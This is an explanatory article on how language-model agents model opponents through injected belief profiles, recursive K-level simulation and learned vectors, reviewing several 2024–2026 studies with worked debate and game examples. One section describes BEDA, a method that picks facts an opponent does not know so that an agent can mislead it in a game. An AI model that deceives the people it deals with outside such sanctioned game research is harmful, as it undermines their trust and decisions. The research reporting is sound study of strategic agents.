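# Opponent modelling in language-model agents: injected belief profiles and recursive simulation

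## What it means for a language-model agent to model another agent

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose actions and then carries them out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides such an agent into the model, which turns one piece of text into another, and the harness, which is ordinary code wrapped around the model. The harness assembles the model's input, processes its output, calls outside tools, keeps track of the task, and repeats the cycle until the task is done. Some agents work for a human user on problems that involve no opponent. Others bargain, debate, bid in auctions or play games against people or other programs. These agents need a way to predict what others will do, because a good move depends on it.

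The prompt is the text given to the model at each call. In a negotiation, it might contain standing instructions, the rules, the offers so far, a few documents fetched by the harness, and a request for the next offer. The model retains nothing between calls, and van Duijn and colleagues describe it as a memoryless function from a prompt to an answer. A bluff by the other side in round two can therefore affect round nine only if the harness copies round two, or a summary of it, back into the prompt. The amount of text is limited by the context window, which is the most a model can process in one call. In the standard design, computation grows with the square of the text's length.

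A language-model agent has few sources of knowledge about an opponent. Training gives it a great deal of general knowledge, such as how utilitarians tend to argue. Knowledge about a particular utilitarian usually has to be in the prompt, or the model has to infer it from the prompt while writing its answer. Someone could also retrain the model on that opponent, but this is rarely practical in the middle of a debate.

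The prompt usually also sets the agent's persona, which is the character, values and commitments that its designer wants it to keep throughout an interaction. A persona can be minimal. One comparison method in *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) used a prompt that cast the model as a "Game Expert" in the hope of better play. A persona can also be central to an agent's purpose, as when a tutoring program has to argue as Immanuel Kant would. An agent may not keep to the persona it is given. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) describes an auction experiment in which researchers gave each agent its own preferences, but human evaluators still gave the agents low scores for "identity alignment".

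### Theory of mind and opponent models

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, aims and intentions to others and to use them to predict behaviour. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff's *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978), which calls this ability a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because attributing them to others helps predict what they will do.

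An opponent model is whatever an agent uses to predict another agent, whether rival or partner. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines it as a function that takes some part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, goals, beliefs, or class of behaviour. The word "opponent" is used because much of the early work was on chess and similar games.

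An agent can model an opponent without any theory of mind. In fictitious play, a procedure from the early 1950s that Albrecht and Stone give as the classical example, each player counts how often the other has taken each action and treats those frequencies as the other's strategy. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) point out in *Beyond Successful Play* that a language model may likewise adapt to an opponent by exploiting learned patterns of behaviour, without inferring what the opponent believes. The distinction hardly matters against an opponent with fixed habits, because a tally of past moves is enough to predict what it will do. It starts to matter when the opponent models the agent and changes strategy in response, because the old frequencies no longer describe how the opponent plays.

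### Two ways to model a utilitarian

Suppose two agents are debating the trolley problem, which asks whether a bystander may pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one. One agent has a Kantian persona and holds that morality consists of duties that good consequences cannot override. The other is a utilitarian and judges acts by the total welfare they produce. The utilitarian has just argued that five deaths are worse than one, and the Kantian has to reply.

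With belief injection, the Kantian agent's designer writes a note about the opponent in advance, and the harness places it in the prompt. The designer might write that the opponent ranks acts by total welfare, has trouble explaining why anyone's rights should hold when violating them would raise the total, and relies on forecasts that nobody can check. The model generates its reply from the note and the transcript in a single call. The reply will probably target the opponent's difficulty with rights, perhaps by asking whether a surgeon may kill one healthy patient to give organs to five others. Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Heterogeneous Debate Engine*, built a tutoring system on this pattern, with Kant and Mill among its debaters.

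Recursive simulation replaces the written note with the model's own prediction. The harness first has the model take the utilitarian's side and predict its next argument, given what the utilitarian expects from a Kantian. A utilitarian would expect the standard argument that one must never use a person merely as a means, and would reply that the man on the side track is not a means to anything, because the five would be saved just as well if the track were empty. The model then returns to the Kantian's side and looks for an argument that this reply does not address. It might replace the argument about means with one about whether anyone could accept, as a rule for everybody, that bystanders may choose who dies.

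The note leads the Kantian to target a standing weakness in utilitarianism, while the simulation leads it to avoid a reply that the utilitarian can anticipate. Albrecht and Stone draw a corresponding distinction between uses of a model. An agent that knows only its opponent's class can pick a strategy prepared for that class, while an agent that can predict the opponent's actions can plan around them. The note takes up some space in the prompt and needs an author who understands utilitarians. The simulation needs extra calls or extra reasoning at every turn, and it is only as good as the model's impersonation of the other side.

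Written profiles, like simulation, can represent beliefs about beliefs. For example, a designer could write "this opponent expects you to cite the rule about means" into the profile. With a profile, the designer derives such beliefs before the debate, whereas with simulation the model derives them during it. The two methods can also be combined, with a written profile supplying the beliefs that a simulated utilitarian needs.

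### Hide-and-seek

Debates are hard to score, but the value of a prediction can be measured in a game with numerical payoffs. In the version of hide-and-seek that Xie and colleagues use to test language models, two players simultaneously choose one of two actions, here called left and right. The seeker gets +1 if the choices match and −1 if they do not, and the hider gets the reverse.

Let q be the probability that the hider goes left. A seeker who goes left wins 1 with probability q and loses 1 with probability 1 − q, so its expected payoff is 2q − 1. The expected payoff of going right is 1 − 2q. The best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given a prediction of what the other agent will do. The seeker's best response is left whenever q is above one half. If q is 0.7, the seeker's expected payoff is +0.4 a round for left and −0.4 for right. If the hider expects the seeker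 to go left with probability 0.7, the hider's expected payoff is −0.4 for left and +0.4 for right, so its best response is right.

Xie and colleagues use 50-round matches. Over that length, an edge of 0.4 points per round adds up to 20 of a possible 50 points if the opponent keeps its habit. If the opponent instead chooses left and right with equal probability, both actions have an expected score of zero, so even a perfect opponent model gives no advantage.

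The arithmetic also shows why winning is weak evidence of a good model. If the true probability is 0.7, forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 both lead the seeker to the right choice, even though the first is off by 0.19 and the second by 0.29.

### Counting depth

The utilitarian in the debate was predicting a Kantian who was predicting the utilitarian. Depth is the number of these layers of prediction. An agent at depth 0 ignores the reasoning of others, and an agent at depth k responds to an opponent of depth k − 1. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, write the rule as a(k) = BR(a(k−1)), where a(k) is the action at depth k and BR stands for best response. The rule does not determine the starting action, a(0), which may be a random choice, a habit, or whatever option stands out.

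In a hide-and-seek game, a hider at depth 0 might go left out of habit. A seeker at depth 1 expects this and goes left. A hider at depth 2 expects that seeker and goes right, and a seeker at depth 3 follows to the right. A hider at depth 4 goes left again, just like the hider at depth 0. A single move therefore cannot show how deeply a player reasons, and Zhang and Sarkar show that some games in earlier tests of language models have the same defect. More depth also doesn't always mean better play, since the depth-3 seeker goes right and loses to the depth-0 hider.

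In the debate, the Kantian who recites the standard line is at depth 0, the utilitarian who prepares for it is at depth 1, and the Kantian who prepares for that utilitarian is at depth 2.

The idea comes from experiments on people. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups name numbers from 0 to 100, with a prize for the number closest to a fixed multiple of the average. She classified players by how many times they seemed to have applied that multiple to a starting guess of 50. With a multiple of two thirds, a player of degree 0 names 50, a player of degree 1 about 33, and a player of degree 2 about 22. Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players' Models of Other Players*, tested a theory in which types of player differ in their model of the other players and in their ability to find the best choice given that model. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural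 Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, later reported that most people reason one to three steps deep.

Researchers number the steps differently. Zhang and colleagues begin at K=1, for an agent that decides without anticipating anyone, so their K=1 is depth 0 here and their K=2 is depth 1. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, begin at −1, for an agent that considers only its own policy. At level 0, their agent also considers its partner's policy, but not what the partner believes about the agent. Xie and colleagues label their programmed opponents ToM0, ToM1 and so on, after theory of mind.

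| Work | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel | degree 0 | degree 1 | degree 2 |
| Zhang and Sarkar | level 0 | level 1 | level 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | K=1 | K=2 | K=3 |
| Xie and colleagues | ToM0 | ToM1 | ToM2 |
| Wagner and colleagues | −1 and 0 | 1 | 2 |

The theory-of-mind (ToM) and level-k scales count depth differently in one case. A ToM0 program learns its opponent's tendency from past moves, and it counts as depth 0 because it attributes no reasoning to the opponent. A level-1 player also attributes no reasoning to its opponent but counts as depth 1. Two papers that report depths one step apart may therefore be describing the same depth of reasoning.

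### What a builder has to settle

Anyone building such an agent has to decide what to tell it about the opponent, how deep the recursive simulation should go, what to do when the opponent model is wrong, and how to protect the persona.

A model can receive a full profile of its opponent, a bare label, a record of past moves, or nothing beyond the transcript. These make very different demands on the model. For example, Zhang and Sarkar gave models either a description that conveyed the opponent's depth or 30 samples of its past play, from which the models had to infer the depth.

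Choosing how deeply to model another agent is a separate task from reasoning correctly at that depth, and Wagner and colleagues complain that work on language models tends to skip it. An agent that reasons too shallowly can miss malice in a rival, while one that reasons too deeply about a partner can suspect plots that don't exist, and it also uses more computation.

Both injected profiles and simulations can misrepresent the opponent. The utilitarian in the debate may defend strict rules because they produce more welfare in the long run, in which case the profile leads the Kantian to raise an objection about rights that the utilitarian has already answered. A profile that was right in the first round can also become outdated as the opponent learns. In a simulation, the model may impersonate a utilitarian who is cleverer or more conventional than the actual opponent. A builder needs some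 way to detect the mismatch and something reasonable for the agent to do in the meantime.

The persona is at risk because advice about winning sits so close to it. If the audience cares mostly about lives saved, the most effective reply may be to show that refusing to pull the lever saves more lives over time. A Kantian agent that rests its case on that argument has abandoned its own position to win. In a strategic override like this, instructions or reasoning about winning make the agent act against its persona. Masłowski and Chudziak try to prevent this by storing identity and strategy in separate modules, but both still shape the reply, so the designer must decide which takes priority when they conflict.

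## Writing an opponent profile into the agent's prompt

A designer who writes a profile of the utilitarian for the Kantian agent must decide what to record, how to word it, where to put it in the prompt, and how the agent should use it. The last decision is easy to neglect because a good description of an opponent seems useful even without instructions for using it.

### What to record

The opponent's type takes the least text to record, since the model has already learned in training what a word such as "utilitarian" means. But that word covers both act utilitarians, who judge each act by its own consequences, and rule utilitarians, who defend whatever rules produce the most welfare when people follow them. The surgeon case is a strong objection only to the act utilitarian's view.

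In *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how much such labels convey. They collected 298,357 games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion and sorted the opponents under seven labels, including "collaborative", "competitive–hardline" and "manipulative". The hardline label was the most common in both bargaining and negotiation, but it described different patterns of behaviour in each. In bargaining, the labels' shares add up to 31.9%, so more than two thirds of the opponents had no label.

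They then gave some agents a more detailed description of the situation and of the opponent's play so far. In live games these agents scored higher by 2.52 percentile points in bargaining, 1.90 in negotiation and 5.91 in persuasion, but all three confidence intervals include zero. The persuasion estimate was negative when the description could change only the agent's choice of strategy, and positive when it could also change the message the agent sent. The evidence is weak, but it fits the sensible rule of leaving out entries that would not alter a reply.

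Knowing an opponent's habits helps the agent predict what the opponent will do when a situation recurs. In hide-and-seek, "goes left in about 70% of rounds" is all the seeker needs. A debater seldom hears exactly the same argument twice, so the Kantian gets more from knowing what the utilitarian believes, including what it believes about Kantians. Listing the opponent's weak points saves the agent from having to derive an objection from those beliefs. From the opponent's depth, the agent can judge how much preparation to expect, and so whether the standard Kantian argument is still worth making.

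### Wording, placement and use

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) includes an abridged opponent profile from an experiment in which two agents negotiate the sale of a car. The profile sorts the opponent's wishes into critical, important and flexible, according to how much each adds to the opponent's payoff. Each line names a contract term and the direction the opponent wants to move it, such as a lower price or faster delivery. An agent can act on these details more easily than on a label like "price-sensitive buyer". A debate profile can be equally specific if it pairs an argument with the opponent's likely reply.

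Their prompt has two parts. The system prompt, which the harness sets once at the start, contains the agent's role, general strategy and preferences. The harness builds the second part again each turn from the dialogue so far, the current offer, instructions for that stage of the negotiation, the opponent profile, and a reminder of the answer format. This division lets the harness revise the profile without changing the agent's role. It also separates the opponent's preferences from the agent's own, which matters when both lists have the same format. It doesn't save any text, because the model has to read both parts at each call.

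Below the list of wishes, the prompt instructs the agent to demand something in return for whatever the opponent badly needs, to push hardest on terms the opponent cares little about, and to give nothing away for free. Although these instructions are sensible, when only the seller had a profile, the seller's payoff fell by 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the buyer's rose by 0.069.

A designer can also have the model apply the profile in a separate step. One prompt in *EpiAgent* (2026) contains the state of the game, the action the model has chosen, and its latest belief about the opponent's type and style of play. The model is instructed to predict only the opponent's most likely next move. The harness can also compare these predictions with the opponent's actual moves to check the profile as the game goes on.

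### A sample profile

For the trolley debate, a profile along these lines would fit in the part of the prompt that the harness assembles at each turn:

> Opponent profile, written before round 1
>
> Type: act utilitarian. It judges each act by the total welfare that act produces. (Source: its published opening statement.)
>
> Beliefs: Five deaths are worse than one, whoever the people are. Rights matter only so far as respecting them raises welfare. It expects you to say that nobody may be used merely as a means.
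>
> Habits: Under pressure it goes back to counting lives. It answers thought experiments by adding facts, for example that the surgeon would be caught. (Source: two earlier debates.)
>
> Weak points: It struggles to explain why the surgeon may not kill one patient to save five when the added facts are ruled out. It relies on forecasts that nobody can check.
>
> Depth: probably 1. It has prepared for the standard Kantian argument but not for a change of argument. (Source: a guess.)
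>
> Use: Before you reply, predict in one sentence how it will answer your argument. If it has prepared that answer, choose another argument. Raise one weak point at a time. If it contradicts this profile, go by what it says. Argue only from Kantian premises, even when another argument would be more persuasive.

The agent uses the habits and the weak points together here. A Kantian agent given only the weak point would bring up the surgeon, be told that the surgeon would be caught, and lose a turn. Given the habit as well, it can rule out discovery when it first describes the case. The model can use the sources in brackets to choose which entries to give up first, and a human reader can use them to choose which to check. The profile is roughly 200 words, which is little text for one call.

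### The Heterogeneous Debate Engine

The Heterogeneous Debate Engine, which Masłowski and Chudziak presented in March 2026, uses fixed profiles to stage ethics debates for students. Agents playing philosophers form two teams. Each team first works out a common position, then a Socratic moderator questions its members about gaps in their reasoning, and finally the teams debate the trolley problem for ten turns. In each agent, a module called ID-RAG retrieves the philosopher's beliefs and filters out material that conflicts with them, and another called ToM-Lite deals with the opponents.

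ToM-Lite gives each agent a *weakness_map* of the rival schools, which the agent uses to prepare counter-arguments. The map describes schools rather than individual opponents, and it stays the same throughout the debate. Of the entries in the sample profile, it includes type and weak points but not habits or depth. Masłowski and Chudziak do not print the text of a map, so another designer cannot copy it or judge how much its wording matters.

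To see what each module contributes, they ran the system with both modules, with each one alone, and with neither. All four variants used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and could retrieve passages from the philosophers' works. Kant and Aquinas debated Mill and Bentham, and at turn four the system injected one of two challenges. The first was the question of whether pushing a person differs morally from pulling a lever, and the second was the supposition that the five were murderers and the one a scientist who could cure cancer. Each variant ran once with each challenge, for eight debates in all, so each figure in the table is an average over two debates.

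| Variant | Doctrinal accuracy | Cross-referencing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither module | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| ID-RAG only | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| ToM-Lite only | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Both modules | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Both scores are based on word counts, not on the quality of the arguments. A turn is doctrinally accurate if it contains at least two keywords of the agent's own school, such as "duty" and "categorical imperative" for Kant. Cross-referencing is the share of turns that refer to an opponent's framework. Masłowski and Chudziak report that ToM-Lite changed cross-referencing by "+35%", meaning 35 percentage points, so the score rose eightfold. If the score covers all ten turns in each of the two debates, it rose from one turn in twenty to eight in twenty.

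An agent with a list of utilitarianism's weak points in its prompt will tend to mention utilitarianism. The rise in cross-referencing therefore shows that the profile affected the output, but it is weak evidence that the arguments improved. The samples are also tiny. With both modules on, cross-referencing averaged 0.45 across two debates. It was 0.60 in the debate about the scientist, so it must have been 0.30 in the other. That difference of 0.30 between two debates with the same set-up is almost as large as the 0.35 that ToM-Lite seems to add.

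The rise in doctrinal accuracy from 0.51 to 0.79 is more surprising, since ToM-Lite contains information about the other side. Masłowski and Chudziak suggest that an agent has to spell out its own framework in order to argue against another. That is plausible, but a text about the quarrel between two schools may also simply lead agents to use the vocabulary of both. Giving a control group of agents an equally long note about an unrelated school would help separate the two explanations.

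Their other experiments varied who debated whom but not the profiles. After an injected challenge, teams from opposed schools discussed relevant philosophical content in every turn, while two teams of virtue ethicists almost never did (1.00 against 0.06, again measured by keywords). In a pilot with 22 students, the five who read a debate between opposed schools improved their written reasoning by 2.20 points out of 6. Students who had a single AI tutor gained 0.20 or 0.40, depending on the tutor, and those who read a debate among virtue ethicists lost 0.29. Every debate the students read used ToM-Lite, so none of this gain can be attributed to the opponent profiles.

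Masłowski and Chudziak chose fixed profiles because they consider recursive simulation computationally intensive and wanted to avoid the delay. They did not build a recursive version for comparison or measure how long either method takes. To support the claim that recursion is computationally intensive, they cite *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024). Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 models written tests on matters such as false beliefs, irony and hints, and compared their answers with those of human participants. No agent in that study simulated another, and the paper reports no figures for computation or response time. Extra model calls do take time, so recursive simulation is probably slower, but neither paper shows by how much.

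### Estimated beliefs as limits on what the agent says

A designer can have a separate program estimate the opponent's beliefs during the conversation instead of fixing the profile beforehand. *BEDA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such estimates to restrict what the agent may talk about.

Their method starts from a list of facts relevant to the game, which the designer supplies. A classifier built on BERT, a language model far smaller than the ones that write the dialogue, reads the conversation and estimates two probabilities for each fact E: that E is true, and that the opponent knows E. For an agent A that wants to mislead an opponent B, the system selects only facts that satisfy both of these conditions:

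P_A(E) ≥ 1 − ε and P_A(¬K_B E) ≥ 1 − ε

Here P_A is the probability that A's estimator assigns, K_B E means that B knows E, ¬ means "not", and ε is the amount of doubt the designer will tolerate. With ε at 0.1, the agent must be at least 90% sure that the fact is true and at least 90% sure that the opponent does not know it. For a cooperative message, the second condition becomes P_A(K_B E) ≥ 1 − ε, which limits the agent to common ground. A language model then writes a message around a selected fact. Li and colleagues train only the classifier.

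In one of the test games, a homeowner tries to steer a burglar to the wrong one of two containers. In one example, the burglar does not know that a noise is coming from the container with the watch in it. The homeowner brings up the noise as a reason for suspicion, and the burglar picks the other container. With GPT-4.1-nano, the homeowner succeeded in 52.7% of games without belief estimates, 59.3% with random ones, and 73.3% with the classifier's. The random condition shows that most of the gain for this model came from having the right beliefs rather than extra text. The method raised the success rate for all seven models tested, by between 5.0 and 20.6 points.

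A second game comes closer to testing ordinary belief injection. Two agents hold different lists of friends and have to find the one friend they share. Li and colleagues compared their method with MindDial, an earlier system that puts all the estimated beliefs into the prompt without specifying how the model should use them.

| Success rate in finding the shared friend (%) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
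| No beliefs | 10.7 | 75.0 |
| Random beliefs | 14.3 | 75.1 |
| All estimated beliefs in the prompt (MindDial) | 24.3 | 76.0 |
| Estimated beliefs as limits (BEDA) | 41.1 | 82.5 |

GPT-4 did about as well with random beliefs in its prompt as with the full set of estimated ones. GPT-3.5 benefited from the full set, but benefited considerably more when the system chose which beliefs to include. Li and colleagues conclude that estimating beliefs is not enough without a rule for using them. However, Qwen2.5-7B found the friend slightly less often with the rule (31.9% of games) than without it (33.3%).

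The method needs training dialogues labelled with what each side knew. Li and colleagues used 400 to 1,000 per game. The classifier was about 90% accurate in the two games above but only 74% accurate in a negotiation over camping supplies, where the agents' interests partly conflict. The method also needs the list of facts in advance. For the trolley debate, a designer would have to list the arguments a Kantian might use and train the classifier to estimate which of them the utilitarian expects, so that the Kantian could pick from the others. That seems feasible for a well-worn dilemma but much harder for an open-ended debate.

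### A profile written before each turn

The model can also write the profile itself. In *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025) split each turn into two calls. In the first, the model describes mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions, both its own and those it infers in its partner. In the second, it writes its message with that description in the prompt. The designer doesn't need to know anything about the partner beforehand, and the description can change from turn to turn.

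This works to some extent with prompting alone. To improve on it, Hwang and colleagues trained a version called ToMA. They took the opening turns of conversations between two characters with private goals and had the model write two descriptions for each and two possible messages per description. They then simulated up to four further turns after each message, and a second model scored how far both characters had reached their goals. The researchers trained the original model on the descriptions and messages that led to the best scores. Once trained, ToMA writes one description and one message without running the simulation.

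They tested it on Sotopia, a set of social scenarios that range from cooperation to open conflict. Another model rated each conversation on goals achieved, the state of the relationship and knowledge gained. The table shows the average of the three ratings across all scenarios.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.17 | 4.62 | 3.82 |
| Prompted to describe mental states | 3.65 | 4.74 | 4.41 |
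| Trained on successful messages only | 4.18 | 4.88 | 4.45 |
| ToMA | 4.41 | 5.05 | 5.15 |

ToMA is ahead in every column, but a good part of its lead comes from training on successful messages, without mental states (third row). That training alone raised the smallest model's score from 3.17 to 4.18, and adding mental states raised it only another 0.23. The Llama model gained slightly more from the mental states (0.70) than from the messages (0.63).

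These scores reward joint success, which matters to anyone building a competitive agent. In the main test, both sides ran the same model and the ratings were averaged over the two, and training favoured messages that helped both characters. Hwang and colleagues also tested the agent with untrained partners of various sizes, using only the hard scenarios and scoring the agent's own goals separately. The 7B version of ToMA scored higher than the merely prompted 7B model with three of four partners and slightly lower with the fourth (4.34 against 4.35). The 3B version won two of its four comparisons and lost the other two. So the method seems to help an agent reach agreements that suit both sides, but there is less reason to expect it to help a small agent beat a rival.

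ToMA adds a moderate amount of computation and delay. It generated 251 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, compared with 204 for the original model. It also makes one extra call per turn, which added about 4.5 seconds on a single NVIDIA L40S graphics processor. That delay would probably matter less in a tutoring debate than in a fast-moving auction.

### Learned vectors in place of text

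All the profiles so far are written in sentences, and a sentence tends to express only one guess. For example, "The utilitarian will appeal to the numbers" leaves out the smaller chance that it will attack the idea of duty. In *TOM2VEC* (October 2026), Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues replace the sentences with ten vectors, which are lists of numbers in the format the model uses for its internal calculations. They argue that a vector can hold several possibilities at once.

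The vectors come from a kind of supervised mind-reading. Two copies of the same model, Qwen3-8B, play together, and one of them writes out its reasoning. The researchers record that copy's internal state at the start, at the end, and at eight points in between. They then train the other copy, which cannot see the reasoning, to produce ten vectors that match those states as closely as possible. The training minimises

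L = 1 − (1/10) Σ cos(ẑₖ, zₖ)

where zₖ is the k-th recorded state, ẑₖ is the prediction for it, and the cosine equals 1 when the two point in the same direction. The agent gets no reward for winning. Once trained, it produces its ten vectors first and then reasons and acts with them in its context, without access to the partner's thoughts.

In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, the vectors raised the average score from 94.7 to 106.7. A delivered soup normally earns 20 points, so the gain is a little over half a soup per game. Prompting the model to think about its partner raised the score only to 96.4, and training it to write out the partner's reasoning in words raised it to 97.6. An agent that received the partner's actual intention and next action scored 117.7, so the vectors produced about half the gain that perfect information did. When paired with GPT-5.4, which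 had played no part in the training, the trained agent scored 17.3 points more than the untrained one.

The evidence from negotiation is weaker. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 62% to 71%. Sivakumaran and colleagues call this a significant improvement in their main text, but their appendix shows that it is not statistically significant against any of the alternatives. Simple prompting reached 68%, and with 100 negotiations per method, a three-point gap could easily be chance.

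Producing the vectors adds about 1.15 seconds to a query that already takes 11.5 seconds. This is less than ToMA's extra call adds, although the two teams used different hardware. Training needs about five times as much memory as running the model, a partner whose reasoning the designer can record, and access to the agent's internal states, which rules out models that a company offers only through an online service. People also can't read or correct the ten vectors as they could a written profile, for example by changing the line about rule utilitarians if the Kantian keeps misjudging its opponent.

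## Simulating the opponent's reasoning recursively

Without a written profile, the agent has to get its predictions of the opponent from the model itself. Zhang and colleagues' K-Level Reasoning makes a separate model call for each layer of prediction, so each step is easy to see.

### One call per player at each layer

The method has two stages. In the first, anticipation, the model predicts the move of another player, j:

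â(j, 1) = LLM(E, H_j)

â(j, m) = LLM(E, H_j, â(others, m − 1)) for m > 1

LLM(…) is one call to the model with the items in brackets in its prompt. E is the current situation, H_j is the public record of j's past moves, the hat marks a prediction, and "others" means everyone except j. In the second stage, reasoning, the agent i chooses its own move in the same way:

a(i, k) = LLM(E, H_i, â(others, k − 1))

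The levels m and k run one ahead of depth, so level 1 is depth 0.

In code, this is one function that calls itself. To get a player's move at level 1, the function calls the language model once with the situation and that player's record. At a higher level, it first runs itself for every other player at one level lower, then calls the model once more with their predicted moves added to the prompt.

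In the trolley debate at level 3, which is depth 2, the function works from the bottom up. One call reads the Kantian's past turns and predicts its next argument. A second call reads the utilitarian's past turns and that prediction, then predicts the utilitarian's reply. A final call uses that reply to write the Kantian's real argument. The method therefore simulates the Kantian as the utilitarian sees it, using only the Kantian's public record. With five players, the same depth takes 21 calls if the harness reuses no results.

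Each layer's prompt includes the moves predicted in the previous layer, but not the model's reasons for those predictions or any doubts about them. In one game, the prompt attributes the predictions to "another game expert" and lists them, for example that Bob might choose 50 and Cindy 57.

### Guessing 0.8 of the average

That game is a version of Nagel's guessing game. Five players each name a whole number from 1 to 100, and whoever comes closest to 0.8 times the average wins the round. Players who name the same number can win together. At depth 1, a player expects an average of 50 and names 40. At depth 2, a player expects everyone else to name 40 and so names 32. One more step, to depth 3, gives 25.6.

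The sequence leaves out the effect of the player's own number on the average. If the four others name 50, the number that exactly hits the target is the solution to x = 0.8 × (200 + x) / 5, or about 38. GPT-4 left out this effect too. In one sample answer, it averaged four predicted numbers to 51.75, multiplied by 0.8, and settled on 41 or 42, when the exact answer was about 39. The error seldom matters, because a player only has to be closer to the target than the others. Against four players who name 50, any whole number from 21 to 49 wins.

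Zhang and colleagues therefore measured depth from the number itself, using the first round:

depth = log(choice / 50) / log(0.8)

A choice of 40 scores 1 and a choice of 32 scores 2. GPT-4 chose 32.79 on average at level 3, which scores 1.89, and 38.42 at level 2, which scores 1.18. With a plain prompt it scored only 0.25. Zhang and colleagues point out that 1.89 is close to the 1.91 scored by financial newspaper readers who had played the game with a multiplier of two thirds. But the readers chose their own depth of reasoning, while the harness imposed two layers of simulation on GPT-4, so a score near 2 mainly confirms that the model could carry them out.

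A low guess can also have causes other than repeated steps of reasoning. In *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) ran a two-player version of the game with a multiplier of two thirds. GPT-4o's average guess of 11.2 converts to a depth of 3.69, but its explanations contained only 2.27 layers of perspective on average. A formula that economists use to imitate human learning, with no language model in it, also averaged 11.2. With two players the lower number always wins, so a player can aim low without working through any layers.

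### Results with GPT-4

The main experiments used GPT-4, a model from 2023, so they are better evidence about the method than about current models. Zhang and colleagues compared seven ways of prompting. In each contest, one player used one method and its opponents all used the same method as each other. Besides the guessing game, the tasks included a daily auction in which five residents bid for enough water for one person, and a negotiation in which two agents divided fruit and vegetables that they valued differently. The table gives averages over all types of opponent.

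| Method | Guessing game: rounds won | Auction: days survived out of 10 | Negotiation: games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.16 | 6.51 | 39% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.42 | 7.44 | 54% |
| Predict opponents, then decide, in one call | 0.40 | 6.17 | 54% |
| K-Level Reasoning | 0.65 | 9.01 | 59% |

The gap between 0.40 and 0.65 is good evidence for simulating opponents in separate calls, but it can't show that beliefs about beliefs help. These experiments ran at level 2, which is only depth 1, so the simulated opponents did not anticipate anyone. Both methods predicted the opponents and then chose a number. K-Level Reasoning predicted each opponent in a fresh call with that opponent's own record, while the other prompt had the model predict everybody from the agent's perspective. The predictions from fresh calls were closer to the true average from the first round onwards. Zhang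 and colleagues also tried level 3, with mixed results that depended on the opponent.

A second complication is that the opponents were also GPT-4. Simulating such an opponent with a fresh call to GPT-4 comes close to running the opponent itself, and a person or a different model would presumably be harder to simulate. Tests against simple programs partly address this concern. K-Level Reasoning won 97% of rounds against programs that always chose 40. Against programs that repeated the previous round's target, it won 75%, while the one-call prediction prompt won 6%. When the programs added random variation to that target, K-Level Reasoning's win rate fell to 18%, about what one player in five would get by chance.

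Each pairing in the guessing game and the auction played only ten games, with up to ten rounds per game. The differences in win rate and survival were statistically significant, but the sample is small, and the rounds within a game are not independent of one another. The negotiation results come from 100 games per pairing, repeated in three trials.

The negotiation game has the same defect as hide-and-seek, because players reasoning at different depths can make the same move. In the simplified version that Zhang and Sarkar analyse, each side claims some of the items, and both get nothing if their claims overlap. The best response to any claim is to claim everything left. If a depth-0 player claims the peppers, a depth-1 player claims the rest, and a depth-2 player claims the peppers again. The 59% win rate is therefore evidence of better deals but not of deeper reasoning.

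The method made no significant difference to GPT-4o's overall score on the hard scenarios of Sotopia, the social benchmark that Hwang and colleagues also used. GPT-4o scored 3.59 with the method and 3.51 with a plain prompt. The smaller Llama 3.1 70B improved from 2.98 to 3.52. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the GPT-4 judge favoured answers from related models, which would leave GPT-4o little room to improve. GPT-4o may also have already been taking its partner's view into account.

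### What a single prediction leaves out

K-Level Reasoning keeps one predicted move per player, while the full mathematical treatment keeps probabilities over everything the other agent might believe. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) based this treatment on the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that cannot see the whole state of its world. In a POMDP, the agent assigns a probability to each possible state, revises those probabilities after every observation, and chooses the action with the best expected result over time.

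Their interactive POMDP adds the other agent to the state. An agent i at level l is uncertain about which element of this set it faces:

IS(i, l) = S × M(j, l − 1)

S contains the possible physical states, and M(j, l − 1) contains the possible models of the other agent, j, up to level l − 1. A model of j includes j's own beliefs, which are probabilities over physical states and models of i. The nesting stops at level 0, where agents hold no beliefs about each other's reasoning. Because M(j, l − 1) includes lower levels, agent i can assign some probability to a shallow opponent and some to a deep one. K-Level Reasoning, as the equations define it, instead assumes that every opponent is exactly one level below the agent.

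Agent i revises its beliefs after each step. For every model of j, it solves j's decision problem to find what j would have done, then considers what j might have observed and how j's beliefs would have changed. It raises the probability of the models that fit its own observations and lowers the rest. With M models at each of l levels, this requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels.

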